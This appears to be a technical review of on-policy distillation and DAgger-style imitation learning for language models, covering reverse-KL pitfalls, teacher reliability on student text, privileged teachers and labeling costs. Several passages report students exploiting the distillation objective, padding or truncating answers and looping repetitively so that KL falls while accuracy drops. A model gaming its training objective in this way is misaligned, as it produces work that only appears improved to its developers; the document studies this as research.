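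If training starts with the bad student, almost every run from A goes through the detour. On these runs and the runs from B, the bad student's average loss is still 2.30, but the good student's is 9.21, because it is scored on a detour it wouldn't have taken. Training therefore keeps the bad student, which produces more of the same data. Only runs that start at A and turn right favor the good student, and the bad student produces about one of these in 20,000 runs.

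Liu and colleagues prove that this happens with forward KL, reverse KL, mixtures of the two and clipped versions, whether training uses all past rollouts or only the latest. They list *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) among recent studies that use a local reverse-KL loss of this kind.

The bad student has zero regret here because it is the better of the two on the runs it generated. DAgger's theorem still holds, but its guarantee is weak because the error term $\epsilon_N$ is large. A good student exists, but it isn't good on the states visited in training.

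A neural network might escape this trap by learning to turn right at A while keeping the bad student's behavior on the detour. That is impossible in the example, which has only two students and assumes that each update selects the better one rather than making a small change. The example therefore shows that common objectives have no general guarantee, but not that distillation runs often get stuck this way.

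### Repairing the comparison

Liu and colleagues fix the problem by giving less weight to prefixes that a candidate student would rarely write. If student $\pi_t$ generated prefix ξ, then a candidate π's loss there gets the weight

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P^\pi(\xi)}{P^{\pi_t}(\xi)}\right\}$$

where $P^\pi(\xi)$ is the probability that π produces ξ. Without the limit of 1, a prefix that is rare under $\pi_t$ but common under π could get an enormous weight. The method also caps each candidate's total loss per run at 1.

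In the example, the good student reaches the detour from A about 1% as often as the bad one, so its loss there counts as only 0.01. The bad student's mistake at A counts as 1, so on a run through the detour, the good student's loss is now 0.99 lower.

The full algorithm starts with equal weights on all candidates, picks one at random in proportion to its weight, and runs it. It then multiplies each candidate's weight by $e^{-\ell/256}$, where $\ell$ is that candidate's corrected loss minus that of the one that ran. In the example, the good student gains an average of 0.49 per run, so after 2,000 runs its weight is typically about 46 times that of the bad student.

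After $n$ runs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the student with the largest weight satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi) \le O\left(B\left[\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi) + \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}\right]\right)$$

where KL is the reverse KL from the teacher over whole runs. The factor $B$ is large when most of a student's loss comes from a few extreme runs, and it can grow with length. No method can improve on this dependence on $B$ in general. Like the theoretical form of NAIL, the algorithm keeps a weight for every candidate, so it is not yet practical for a transformer.

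Student rollouts aren't necessary for this guarantee either. Liu and colleagues get the same bound from the teacher's runs by capping the total loss on each run at 1 and choosing the student with the lowest average capped loss. This is consistent with Rohatgi and colleagues' result for the ρ-estimator.

### A token the student never samples

So far, the student has had access to the teacher's full next-token distribution. In Thinking Machines' method, it gets only the teacher's probability for the token it sampled, so training does little to raise the probability of a good token that the student almost never samples.

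Suppose our coding agent has written "edit src/" and three tokens can follow. The teacher gives "parser" 90%, "lexer" 9% and "utils" 1%. The student gives "parser" 0.01%, "lexer" 60% and "utils" 39.99%. The student samples "parser" about once in 10,000 visits to this prefix.

The student usually samples "lexer". The training signal is $\ln(0.09/0.6)$, or −1.9, so the update makes "lexer" less likely. With a step size of 0.1 on the raw scores, "lexer" falls from 60% to about 56.3%, "utils" rises from 40% to about 43.7%, and "parser" rises only from 0.0100% to 0.0101%. Almost all the probability that "lexer" loses goes to "utils", the teacher's least preferred option. Later updates will also penalize "utils", but they will mostly move probability back to "lexer".

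If the student does sample "parser", the signal is +9.1, which strongly reinforces the right token. The method is therefore correct on average, but this depends on the student sampling "parser", which may never happen during training.

Revealing the full distribution does not solve this if the loss is reverse KL, because the gradient of reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability. The gradient on the score of "parser" has an average size of about 0.001 for reverse KL and 0.9 for forward KL. With the same step size, forward KL would make "parser" the student's first choice in fewer than 100 updates, while reverse KL would need several thousand.

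*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes how strongly to reward or penalize a sampled token from where the probability should go. Giving tokens credit for later events, as MiniLLM does, addresses only the strength of the signal and doesn't identify the right replacement token.

Liu and colleagues prove that seeing only the sampled token's probability can increase the number of runs any online method needs, even if the student can represent the teacher exactly. In the worst case, the number grows by a factor of about $m/\ln(em)$, where $m$ is the smallest of three numbers: the number of actions, the number of candidate students, and a limit on how much likelier a run can be under a student than under the teacher. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, if the other two numbers are at least as large, the factor is about 8,000, ignoring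 constant factors.

Learning from the teacher's own text avoids this penalty. Tokens in that text reflect the teacher's probabilities, whereas student-written tokens mostly reflect the student's, so a single demonstration at this prefix has a 90% chance of containing "parser".

### One token or many in practice

Missing tokens are common in real training runs. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu et al., 2026) examined tokens that teachers favored but students rarely chose. The students gave these tokens a median probability of about 0.02%. With four rollouts per prompt, 95.5% of them had less than a 1% chance of appearing.

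Yu and colleagues then trained a student model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to directly raise the probability of the missing tokens. Its average accuracy on math problems rose from a baseline of 6.9% to 18.3%. Their full method, TIDE, reached about 20% by also limiting the penalty for tokens to which the teacher assigns almost no probability. The limit matters because the most negative 1% of tokens had contributed nearly half of the total gradient.

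Fu and colleagues found smaller benefits. Their student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 28.2% on five math benchmarks, and the teacher averaged 56.0%. They compared single-token feedback with a method that uses the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens at each prefix, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

| Feedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sampled token | 36.4% |
| Sampled token, ignoring mismatched special tokens | 40.7% |
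| Teacher's top K tokens | 41.7% |
| Teacher's top K tokens, ignoring mismatched special tokens | 41.5% |

Most of the 5.3-point gain from top-K feedback disappears once the single-token method ignores special tokens that the two models represent differently. For example, if the student splits a formatting marker into different pieces than the teacher would, the teacher may give the first piece a low probability even though the marker is the same. Top-K feedback seems to help partly because it is less sensitive to this mismatch.

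On the AIME 2024 benchmark, top-K feedback alone scored 17.7%, compared with 20.4% for a sampled token. It did better, at 23.6% against 21.6%, only when the student's rollouts excluded very unlikely tokens. When the researchers trained one student on math and household tasks together, adding the sampled token to the teacher's top-K list lowered the average math score from 41.7% to 26.9%, below the untrained student's. These results support giving the student more information about the teacher's alternatives, but they don't show that a longer list is always better.

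### Close token matches and bad answers

Yu and colleagues found students with very low reverse KL that kept repeating themselves, although Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable" because a low KL always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behavior. One response contained "I hope it is correct" 149 times. During training, the share of responses with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%.

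The teacher is conditioned on the student's prefix, so once a sentence has appeared often enough, the teacher also assigns high probability to repeating it. In controlled tests, sixteen repetitions reduced the KL by a factor of 63. When Yu and colleagues gave the teacher prefixes from the student's loops, the teacher continued the loop 93% of the time. The student then receives almost no signal to stop repeating.

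This doesn't contradict Thinking Machines' claim if KL means the total over a whole response. Suppose the student loops in 48% of its responses and the teacher in only 1%. The whole-response KL must then be at least

$$0.48\ln\frac{0.48}{0.01} + 0.52\ln\frac{0.52}{0.99} \approx 1.5$$

But spread over 22,000 tokens, that is only about 0.00007 per token. A student can loop half the time and still have an average that looks almost perfect, because the important disagreement occurs where the loop begins.

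Averaging over tokens causes another problem, which *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls length exploitation. Suppose a wrong 200-token solution has log ratios that add up to −100, for an average of −0.5. If the student adds 1,800 filler tokens to which it and the teacher assign equal probability, the average improves to −0.05, though the solution is still wrong. The student can also do the opposite, writing an opening phrase to which the teacher assigns high probability and then stopping before the difficult part.

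Wang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and found that responses grew until they hit the length limit. In another run, responses shrank to a few safe words. In both cases, the average score from the teacher rose while accuracy fell.

They describe this as the student exploiting the objective, but with a discount factor of zero, a token gets no credit for diluting an average later on. Averaging over each response instead weakens every correction in a long answer, including corrections to the original mistake. MiniLLM's whole-response objective, in contrast, gives the student a direct incentive to stop early if further text would add more disagreement. Song and Zheng report that without length normalization or mixing in the teacher's tokens, MiniLLM's reverse KL can fall while the student learns to write short, repetitive or meaningless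 responses.

A student also learns less from positions where it already matches the teacher closely. When Yu and colleagues trained a student only on the 60% of positions with the best match, its accuracy barely changed, from 6.9% to 7.2%. Training on the 20% with the worst match raised it to 14.6%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, found that answers can get worse even as the KL falls. They used five versions of on-policy distillation to train Qwen-3 and Phi-4 models only on competition math problems that the models were failing. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations while the training KL kept falling. If gains and losses were equally likely, all eight results would go in the same direction only 0.8% of the time. The same training raised accuracy by 4.6 points when the problems were not mainly ones that the student failed.

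## Are the teacher's labels right on the student's text?

DAgger assumes that the expert gives the right action in any state the learner reaches. That is plausible for a human driver, who can still steer back from the shoulder of the road. A teacher model continuing a weaker model's flawed reasoning may do much worse than it does on its own text. NAIL can handle random label noise, which averages out over many queries. But a given prefix can mislead the teacher in the same direction every time, so the resulting errors don't average out.

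DAgger's theorem still holds for a teacher like this, but if the teacher can't recover from the student's mistakes, μ is large, so the guarantee is weak.

### Can any policy recover, and can this teacher?

A teacher may fail after a student's mistake because no policy could succeed from there, or because this teacher is bad at recovering. If a coding agent has deleted the only copy of some data, no policy can finish a task that needs the data. If a student makes a mistake halfway through a math problem, a good enough policy can write that the last step was wrong and start again, as long as it has tokens left and hasn't submitted an answer.

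μ doesn't separate these cases, because it depends on how well the labeling expert would do. To tell them apart, a developer can have other policies continue from the same prefix. One success proves that recovery is possible, although a string of failures doesn't prove that it is impossible.

### Measuring μ by completion

Suppose that the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer. The teacher's expected reward from a prefix $s$ is then the probability that it gets the answer right when it continues from $s$. Call this its completion accuracy, $A(s)$. Adding a token $y$ always produces the same new prefix, $sy$, so the expected reward for choosing $y$ and then letting the teacher take over is $A(sy)$. The cost of the token in the definition of μ is therefore

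$$V^E(s) - Q^E(s,y) = A(s) - A(sy)$$

which is the fall in completion accuracy across that token, and μ is the largest such fall. For an agent, $A(sy)$ has to be averaged over the observations that the environment might return. This identity is an inference from the definitions, and the experiments below did not set out to test it.

By the performance difference lemma, an average completion curve must start at the teacher's score and end at the student's. An experiment can show where along the answer the score falls.

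An average curve can hide a large μ, because one disastrous token in one problem barely moves the average. Measuring single tokens precisely also takes many completions. With 100 completions before a token and 100 after it, the difference has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. To measure a loss of 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.05, a developer could need two million completions on each side. Completion tests are therefore good at finding large, sudden losses, but they can't confirm that every token is nearly harmless.

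### Where completion accuracy falls

*Less is More* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher could finish answers begun by a 1.5-billion-parameter student on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The teacher got 65.30% right when it started from the problem alone, 62.70% after 100 student tokens, and 51.75% after 300, barely more than the student's own 50.95%.

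So 13.55 of the 14.35 points between the two models disappear in the first 300 tokens. If the student acted exactly like the teacher from then on, it would gain only 0.8 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the teacher stops solving the problem and merely continues the text, as it learned to do in pretraining. The student may also have committed to a bad approach by then, and the curve is consistent with both explanations.

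A larger teacher was more reliable on the student's text. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut a 1.7-billion-parameter student's answers at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and had a 4-billion-parameter teacher finish them. Across eight math benchmarks, the teacher scored 57.80% from the problem alone and an average of 53.66% from the student's prefixes, while the student scored 22.51%. Even if the teacher lost no accuracy at the first three cuts, it would still score about 41% at the 80% cut. If the test prefixes were typical, more than half of the fall from the teacher's score to the student's comes in the last fifth of the answer, which is the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found.

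Ma and colleagues then trained the teacher further, either with ordinary reinforcement learning or by rewarding it for reaching the right answer from fixed student prefixes. The last column shows how well the student did after on-policy distillation from each teacher.

| Teacher | From the problem alone | From student prefixes | Gap | Student afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80% | 53.66% | 4.14 | 39.96% |
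| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.60% | 54.15% | 7.45 | 39.37% |
| Reinforcement learning on student prefixes | 60.20% | 56.70% | 3.50 | 41.26% |

Ordinary training made the teacher better at solving problems but hardly any better at completing the student's prefixes correctly, and it didn't help the student. Training the teacher on student prefixes raised its completion accuracy on those same prefixes, so the original teacher had been failing on some that were recoverable. The student improved by only 1 or 2 points as a result, which would be weak evidence by itself, but the teacher trained on prefixes also improved two other distillation methods by about 2 points each.

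*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a teacher failing where recovery was possible. The teacher was the student model itself with a reference solution added to its prompt. It was given prefixes of various lengths from the student's answers on four math datasets and had to complete them. As the prefix got longer, the teacher's accuracy stayed level or rose if the student's full answer was correct, but fell markedly if it was wrong.

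Some of this contrast is built in, because a finished correct answer scores 100% and a finished wrong one scores 0%. But this teacher could have recovered from any unfinished attempt by copying the answer from its prompt, and it often didn't.

Completion accuracy can also change during training, as the student starts to write different prefixes. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) explain that an update at one prefix also changes the student's predictions at others, because the same weights produce all of them. For example, a weak student may pick up the teacher's habit of backtracking and then write longer, more confused answers that the teacher can't continue to a correct answer. Hong, Motwani and colleagues found that training on the teacher's own text first made later on-policy training more productive, even when the first stage barely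 raised the student's score.

### After an agent's first error

A run with many turns may start to go wrong at a particular action. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (Gui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,856 turns from 456 retail tasks in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher 30 billion. In 267 failed tasks, the researchers identified the first turn where the student's action departed from the benchmark's reference behavior. They then compared the average log-probability the teacher gave the student's tokens before that turn with the average after it, correcting for the usual value at each turn number.

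The teacher's log-probabilities were steady before the error, dropped by 0.30 standard deviations when it happened, and stayed low. For two bell curves that far apart, a random turn from before the error scores higher than a random turn from after it only about 58% of the time, so a single turn's score doesn't reliably show whether an error has occurred.

Low log-probabilities don't show that the labels are bad, either. After editing the wrong file, our coding agent might run the wrong tests and draw the wrong conclusion from them, and a good teacher would give all of this low probability. To measure μ, researchers would need the teacher to finish the task from each turn.

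Gui and colleagues still used the signal to save time. They stopped a run once the teacher's log-probabilities, averaged within each turn and summed over turns, fell below a threshold. They kept the turn that triggered the stop, since it contains the mistake the student should learn to avoid, and started later runs from saved good prefixes. This matched training on full runs at 3.73 times the speed.

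Teachers can apparently give useful guidance on an agent's flawed work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested this by having a strong teacher continue runs begun by different models and training a 9-billion-parameter student only on the continuations. The student solved 33.33% of tasks after training on continuations of its own runs, and 29.21% after training on continuations of runs the teacher had begun. Runs begun by two other models gave results in between, but these varied too much to rank. The student learned from whole continuations that the teacher wrote, so the result doesn't directly support having a teacher score the student's tokens.

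### Do labels late in an answer help?

If a teacher can't help the student recover after a few hundred tokens, a developer might as well stop the student there. Zhou and colleagues trained on only the first 100 tokens of each answer. In the 1.5-billion-parameter example, the student's best score was 65.85%, compared with 62.35% when trained on full answers, and each training step took about a twenty-fourth of the time. But when they updated all of the student's weights instead of a small set of added ones, training on full answers did better, by 58.20% to 56.20%.

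Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, divided each rollout into tenths and trained a student on the teacher's scores for only one tenth at a time. The student improved most when trained on early and middle segments. Later segments helped less, and training on some late ones left the student worse than it was before training.

They also trained students on rollouts cut to 10% of the maximum length. For one pair of models, the average math score was 53.3% with short rollouts and 54.8% with full ones. For another pair, the scores were 74.1% and 73.0%. But their limit was 15,360 tokens, so 10% was still about 1,500 tokens, fifteen times as many as Zhou and colleagues used.

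Training on the beginning of a rollout can improve the rest because the same weights produce both. Zhou and colleagues found that the KL divergence at positions beyond the first 100 tokens fell by 30% to 40%, although the student never trained on those positions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect with 2,000-token rollouts. When Zhang, Chai and colleagues gave an untrained student the teacher's opening and let it finish, its score improved much less than after training on short rollouts, so a good opening alone doesn't explain the effect.

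This works only if the beginning of the task contains what the student needs to learn. In a simulated control task where a point had to move around an obstacle, training on the first 25% of each run gave a 93% success rate. Training on the first 20% gave a success rate of zero, because the student learned which way to set off but not how to get past the obstacle. A coding agent could have a similar problem, since it edits files and submits its patch near the end of a run.

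A student model can also learn less math when it trains on only the start of each rollout. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that averaged 11.7% on math benchmarks. After 25 steps on full rollouts, it scored 23.4%. From that point, training on only the first 100 tokens left it at 23.5% after 250 steps, while training on full rollouts brought it to 30.1%.

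The answers of the student trained on short rollouts grew to about 20,000 tokens, and 57% of them hit the length limit, compared with roughly 20% for full rollouts. Zhang, Tang and colleagues attribute this to missing labels for the token that ends an answer, since few answers end within 100 tokens.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, answers instead became two to three times shorter after training on 100 tokens. But they used only 3,200 rollouts (16 per step for 200 steps), while Zhang, Tang and colleagues used 64,000 (256 per step), so the problem may not have had time to appear.

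The choice of teacher may matter more. Zhang, Tang and colleagues used the same 4-billion-parameter teacher as Ma and colleagues, whose results suggest that it can still help a similar student recover late in an answer, in which case late labels are worth keeping. In Zhou and colleagues' teacher-student pair, the teacher could add almost nothing after 300 tokens. This comparison is only suggestive, because training changes the prefixes. Ma and colleagues also found that the method from *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) beat full rollouts by 44.54% to 39.37%, but their tests cut rollouts at 4,096 tokens, far later than 100.

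Zhang, Tang and colleagues save time without losing late labels altogether by stopping each rollout at a random point and giving more weight to the late tokens that remain. If a position is kept in half the rollouts, its loss counts double, so its average contribution is the same as in full training. Their student reached 29.4% with 34% fewer tokens. Removing late labels did not help, as it should have if they did more harm than good in this setting.

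Bad late labels are a bigger danger for whole-response objectives such as MiniLLM's, which give each token credit for everything that follows. Zhang, Chai and colleagues model the teacher's error at position $k$ as independent noise with standard deviation $\delta k$. The expected squared error in the signal for the first of $T$ tokens is then

$$\delta^2 \sum_{k=1}^{T} k^2 \approx \frac{\delta^2 T^3}{3}$$

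For 1,000 tokens, this is about 334 million times the error from giving the first token only its own score. Real teacher errors are unlikely to be independent or to grow in such a regular pattern. Still, in a navigation task, only the token-level method stayed stable once the teacher's and student's original targets were at least 60 degrees apart.

### Why the gap grows in one study and shrinks in another

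Researchers often use the KL divergence between teacher and student to judge whether the teacher is still reliable, but they disagree about how it changes with position. Gui and colleagues found that the divergence fell from 0.62 to 0.37 after roughly the first 150 tokens of a turn. Zhang, Chai and colleagues found that it rose as the student's answer got longer.

A student's prefix can either shrink or widen the gap. The teacher starts to follow the student's reasoning and predict what the student will write, which shrinks the gap. But the student may also drift into text that is unfamiliar to the teacher, which widens it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the models and on how coherent the student's text is.

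*Teach with Blinks* (2026) isolates the first effect in a task that requires noticing small details in images. On 1,732 wrong student answers, the teacher agreed with the student 23.2% of the time before reading the student's reasoning and 99.8% of the time after. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an equally long answer to a different question, agreement stayed between 22.9% and 25.5%. So nearly all of the increase came from the content of the student's reasoning rather than its length.

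What the teacher reads also matters. Gui and colleagues found that the gap shrank within each turn but hardly changed from one turn to the next. They explain that the Qwen3 chat format removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the teacher never sees enough of the student's text to adapt to it.

How a study averages over positions may add to the disagreement. Gui and colleagues measured position relative to the length of each turn, so every turn counted at every point on their curve. If a study averages by token number instead, only long answers contribute to the later points. Those answers probably come from harder problems, which could be part of the reason a curve rises.

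Neither direction shows whether the teacher can help. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) found that, on multilingual reasoning problems, the teacher and student gave increasingly similar probabilities to the student's tokens as the student's prefix grew, but the teacher became less able to reach the correct answer from that prefix. Measuring how often the teacher reaches the correct answer is slower than measuring the gap in probabilities, but it tests whether the teacher can help.

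### When the teacher knows something the student doesn't

So far, the teacher has had the same information as the student. But a teacher may have seen the reference solution, the hidden tests or the location of a bug. Its actions then depend on a context $z$ that the student can't see. If training minimizes forward KL, the best the student can do at a prefix $s$ is to average the teacher's behavior over the possible contexts:

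$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_z P(z \mid s)\,\pi^E(a \mid s,z)$$

$P(z \mid s)$ is how often each context $z$ occurs with the prefix $s$ in the training data. It can differ greatly between recordings and student rollouts, because the teacher's past actions in a recording reveal what the teacher knew.

Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in the parser or the lexer. The teacher knows where it is and edits the right file 99% of the time. When the teacher's recordings show an edit to the parser, the odds are therefore 99 to 1 that the bug is there. The student learns to treat the edit as evidence of the bug's location. But when the student works alone, it picks its first edit at random, so that edit isn't evidence of where the bug is.

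Suppose the student edits the parser and then gets an error message that is three times as likely if the bug is in the lexer. The correct probability that the bug is in the parser is now 25%. A student that treats its own edit as evidence combines odds of 99 to 1 with odds of 1 to 3 and gets 97%. It then edits the parser again and counts that edit as further 99-to-1 evidence. Each edit makes it more confident that the bug is in the parser, even though every error message favors the lexer.

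*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) calls this an auto-suggestive delusion. The model should treat its own actions as interventions, which change the world but are not evidence about the hidden context. The paper shows that a model can learn to do this if the teacher labels the actions the model took, as in DAgger.

In our example, the student edits the parser equally often whether the bug is in the parser or the lexer. After the error message, the teacher's labels therefore point to the lexer about 75% of the time, and the student learns the correct probabilities. After two more such messages, the probability that the bug is in the parser drops below 4%.

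In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy and colleagues (2022) analyze tasks in which the history eventually reveals the hidden context. They prove that on-policy methods handle such tasks better than training on recordings does, because the student learns to recover from its early wrong guesses. Students trained on recordings can get stuck repeating their past actions. On several simulated control tasks, these students did worse with access to the history than without it, while on-policy students used the history to work out the context.

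On-policy labels fix this problem only if the student sees the evidence it needs while it still has time to act on it. If no error message ever shows whether the bug is in the parser or the lexer, the labels teach the student to guess with the right probabilities, but it will still be wrong half the time. If the first wrong guess does permanent damage, finding out later where the bug was won't help.

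Reverse KL, the usual choice for on-policy distillation, also makes the student overconfident because it averages the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. After the first error message, the best student under reverse KL assigns the parser a probability of 9% instead of 25%. The student is overconfident in a correct guess here, but misleading evidence would make it just as overconfident in a wrong one.

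A teacher that already has the answer also never needs to search for it. Suppose the bug could be in any of ten files, and one search would reveal which. The teacher always opens the right file directly, so its labels never include the search. A student trained on these labels opens files at random until it finds the bug, which takes 5.5 attempts on average, whereas searching first would take two turns. More labels from this teacher would not help, because they would not include the search either.

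### Self-distillation with the solution in the prompt

Many developers now create a privileged teacher by giving a copy of the student model extra information. In on-policy self-distillation, the student's prompt contains only the problem, while the teacher's also includes a reference solution. The teacher then scores the student's tokens, which provides detailed feedback without a larger model.

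A capable student can work out a math solution from the problem, so the solution is not hidden in quite the same way as the location of a bug. Labels that guide the student through the next step can therefore teach it something. Labels that favor a correct answer before the student has derived it are more dangerous, because they may teach the student to state answers it has no grounds for.

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested self-distillation on three sizes of Qwen3, using about 29,000 math problems. The table gives the average score on three math competitions and the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Their own method uses forward KL when the student's answer is correct. When the answer is wrong, it uses reverse KL and trains on only the first 100 tokens, where they judged the teacher still reliable.

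| Model | Test | Before training | Plain self-distillation | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Math | 37.1% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| 1.7B | Coding | 32.8% | 18.9% | 24.6% |
| 4B | Math | 61.1% | 62.6% | 64.9% |
| 4B | Coding | 60.3% | 49.2% | 54.1% |
| 8B | Math | 61.7% | 63.7% | 66.4% |
| 8B | Coding | 53.5% | 45.5% | 52.5% |

SFT on the same reference solutions lowered the math score at every size, by 1.3 to 2.5 points. This fits the theory that on-policy labels make better use of a privileged teacher than recordings do. A simpler explanation may be that the solutions were not in the student's own style, since SFT on poorly matched text can hurt performance for that reason alone.

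The coding losses of 8.0 to 13.9 points are larger than the math gains. They could mean that the student learned to rely on information it doesn't have, but training only on math could also have caused them. To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the training with an equally accurate teacher that never sees the solutions and check whether coding still gets worse.

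## What does expert relabeling cost?

DAgger needs an expert label in every state that the learner visits. Developers pay for these labels in computing time, API fees or wages. If a developer collects $N$ student runs and the expert labels $k$ states in each, the total is

$$\text{cost} = N\,(G + k\,p)$$

where $G$ is the cost of generating one run and $p$ is the price of a label. The price depends on who the expert is. It also depends on how many labels the expert gives in the same run, because an expert has to read the history before labeling anything.

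### The price of a label

Suppose our coding agent starts from a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and each of its 40 turns adds 500 tokens from the agent and 500 from the environment. A teacher model costs 1 dollar per million input tokens, 5 dollars per million output tokens, and 10 cents per million cached tokens (input it already processed in the previous call). The dollar amounts are invented, but the ratios are typical of major providers according to *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of how to spend a limited teacher budget. A person earns 50 dollars an hour, reads about 320 tokens a minute, and takes a minute to write each label.

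| Expert | All 40 turns of a run | Average per label | One random turn of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that scores tokens | 4 cents | 0.1 cents | 2 cents |
| Model that writes actions | 22 cents | 0.5 cents | 2 cents |
| Person who writes actions | 138 dollars | 3.40 dollars | 54 dollars |

Most of the cost of an isolated label comes from reading the history that precedes it. A teacher that labels every turn of one run reads each new piece of history at full price only once, but a teacher that labels one turn in each of 40 runs has to read 40 different histories, so the isolated labels cost about four times as much. The same is true of human labelers, although they can skim the history.

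When the teacher writes an action for every turn of a student's run, it reads and writes about as much as if it did the task itself. Full relabeling therefore costs about as much as a demonstration plus the student's run. If the student costs one-fifth as much per token as the teacher, the run adds about 4 cents.

Scoring takes less computation because the teacher can process a finished run in a single pass. Thinking Machines estimated the computation needed to raise a student with 8 billion parameters from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation took $8.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations for the teacher and $8.2 \times 10^{19}$ for the student. More SFT would have taken about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ for the student, and another $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ for the teacher to write the demonstrations. SFT would have needed about 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the demonstrations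 already existed, and 30 times as much if they didn't. Thinking Machines extrapolated the SFT figures from a smaller run. It also calculated the teacher's share for a 32-billion-parameter model, although the teacher in the experiment had only 8 billion.

Scoring the student's tokens with a teacher four times the student's size about doubles the computation. Reading or writing a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. An 8-billion-parameter student therefore uses about 64 billion operations to write a token and train on it, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher uses about the same number to read it.

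Thinking Machines also quote the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), in which on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920. This shows that learning from a teacher's dense feedback can take much less compute than learning from rewards alone, but it doesn't compare student-written text with demonstrations. The GPU hours presumably also exclude the compute used to make the teacher.

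Human labels take far more time to collect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., OpenAI, 2023) collected about 800,000 human judgments of single steps in 75,000 math solutions. If each took 30 seconds, that would be about 6,700 hours of work. The labelers only rated steps as good, bad or neutral, whereas DAgger would require them to write the right step.

People can also label actions poorly when they aren't in control. A pilot normally turns a little, sees how the aircraft responds, and adjusts. In DAgger the learner flies, so the pilot's commands have no visible effect. Ross and colleagues encountered this problem in 2013 when they trained a small drone to avoid trees. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2017), Laskey and colleagues found that people could be highly inconsistent when correcting a robot they were watching.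 In their simulations, DAgger-style labeling worked better than demonstrations for simple linear models, but not for deep networks.

### When single labels beat demonstrations

Foster and colleagues argue against a general advantage for DAgger by comparing methods that use the same number of runs. Li and Zhang (2024) instead compare methods by the number of labeled states in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, and prove that interactive methods can outperform behavior cloning on that measure.

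A short argument shows how counting labels changes the comparison. Suppose the teacher is deterministic and is one of |Π| candidate policies. The student starts with equal weights on all candidates and picks each action from their weighted average. In each run, the developer stops the student at a random turn and asks the teacher for one action. The student then multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the teacher's action.

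The student's total log loss over all the labels is at most $\ln|\Pi|$, because the correct candidate never loses any weight. If the student gave the teacher's action a probability of $q$, its chance of disagreeing was $1-q$, which is never more than the loss $-\ln q$. So over $N$ runs, the student's expected error rate on its own states averages at most $\ln|\Pi|/N$. By the bound μHε, its expected loss of reward is at most

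$$\frac{\mu H \ln|\Pi|}{N}$$

if the developer deploys the student from a randomly chosen round. Behavior cloning loses on the order of $R\ln|\Pi|/n$ after $n$ demonstrations, but each demonstration contains H labels. With a budget of $C$ labels, the two bounds become

$$\text{one label per run: } \frac{\mu H\ln|\Pi|}{C} \qquad\qquad \text{demonstrations: } \frac{R H\ln|\Pi|}{C}$$

If every label costs the same, interaction has the better bound whenever μ is smaller than $R$, the largest possible total reward. In the earlier per-run comparison, μ had to be smaller than $R/H$. For the coding agent, the threshold therefore rises from 0.025 to 1.

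But in our example, an isolated label costs nearly 8 times as much as a label in a demonstration. The isolated label itself costs 2.3 cents, and running the student to the labeled turn costs another 1.9 cents on average, while a label in a demonstration costs about 0.5 cents. Isolated labels therefore have the better bound only if μ is below about 0.13. If the worst mistake is editing the wrong file, with μ = 0.02, their bound is still better by a factor of about 6.5. If the agent can delete the only copy of some data, with μ = 0.9, demonstrations have the better bound. As before, these are only upper bounds.

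Li and Zhang also analyze Warm-Stagger, a hybrid method that combines demonstrations with single-state labels. They prove that it does not do much worse than the better of the two sources alone, and they construct a task in which it needs far fewer labels. Demonstrations help with what they call the cold start. For example, an untrained coding agent might fail to open the right file in every run, so it would learn nothing about editing from labels on those runs. A few demonstrations could get it to the point where corrections are useful. In simulated control tasks, the interactive and hybrid methods consistently beat behavior cloning, provided that an interactive label cost only modestly more than a demonstration label.

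### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

The developer can save more by skipping labels that the student could predict. In selective sampling, the learner requests an expert label only when the candidate policies that fit the labels so far choose different actions.

Suppose the teacher reads short files in full and searches long ones, and the student has to learn the cutoff. If the teacher read a 300-line file in full and searched a 500-line one, the student needs the teacher's labels only for files between those lengths. When file lengths arrive in random order, the chance that the next file falls in the uncertain range is about 2 divided by the number of files seen so far. The student would therefore need labels for only 20 of the first 10,000 files.

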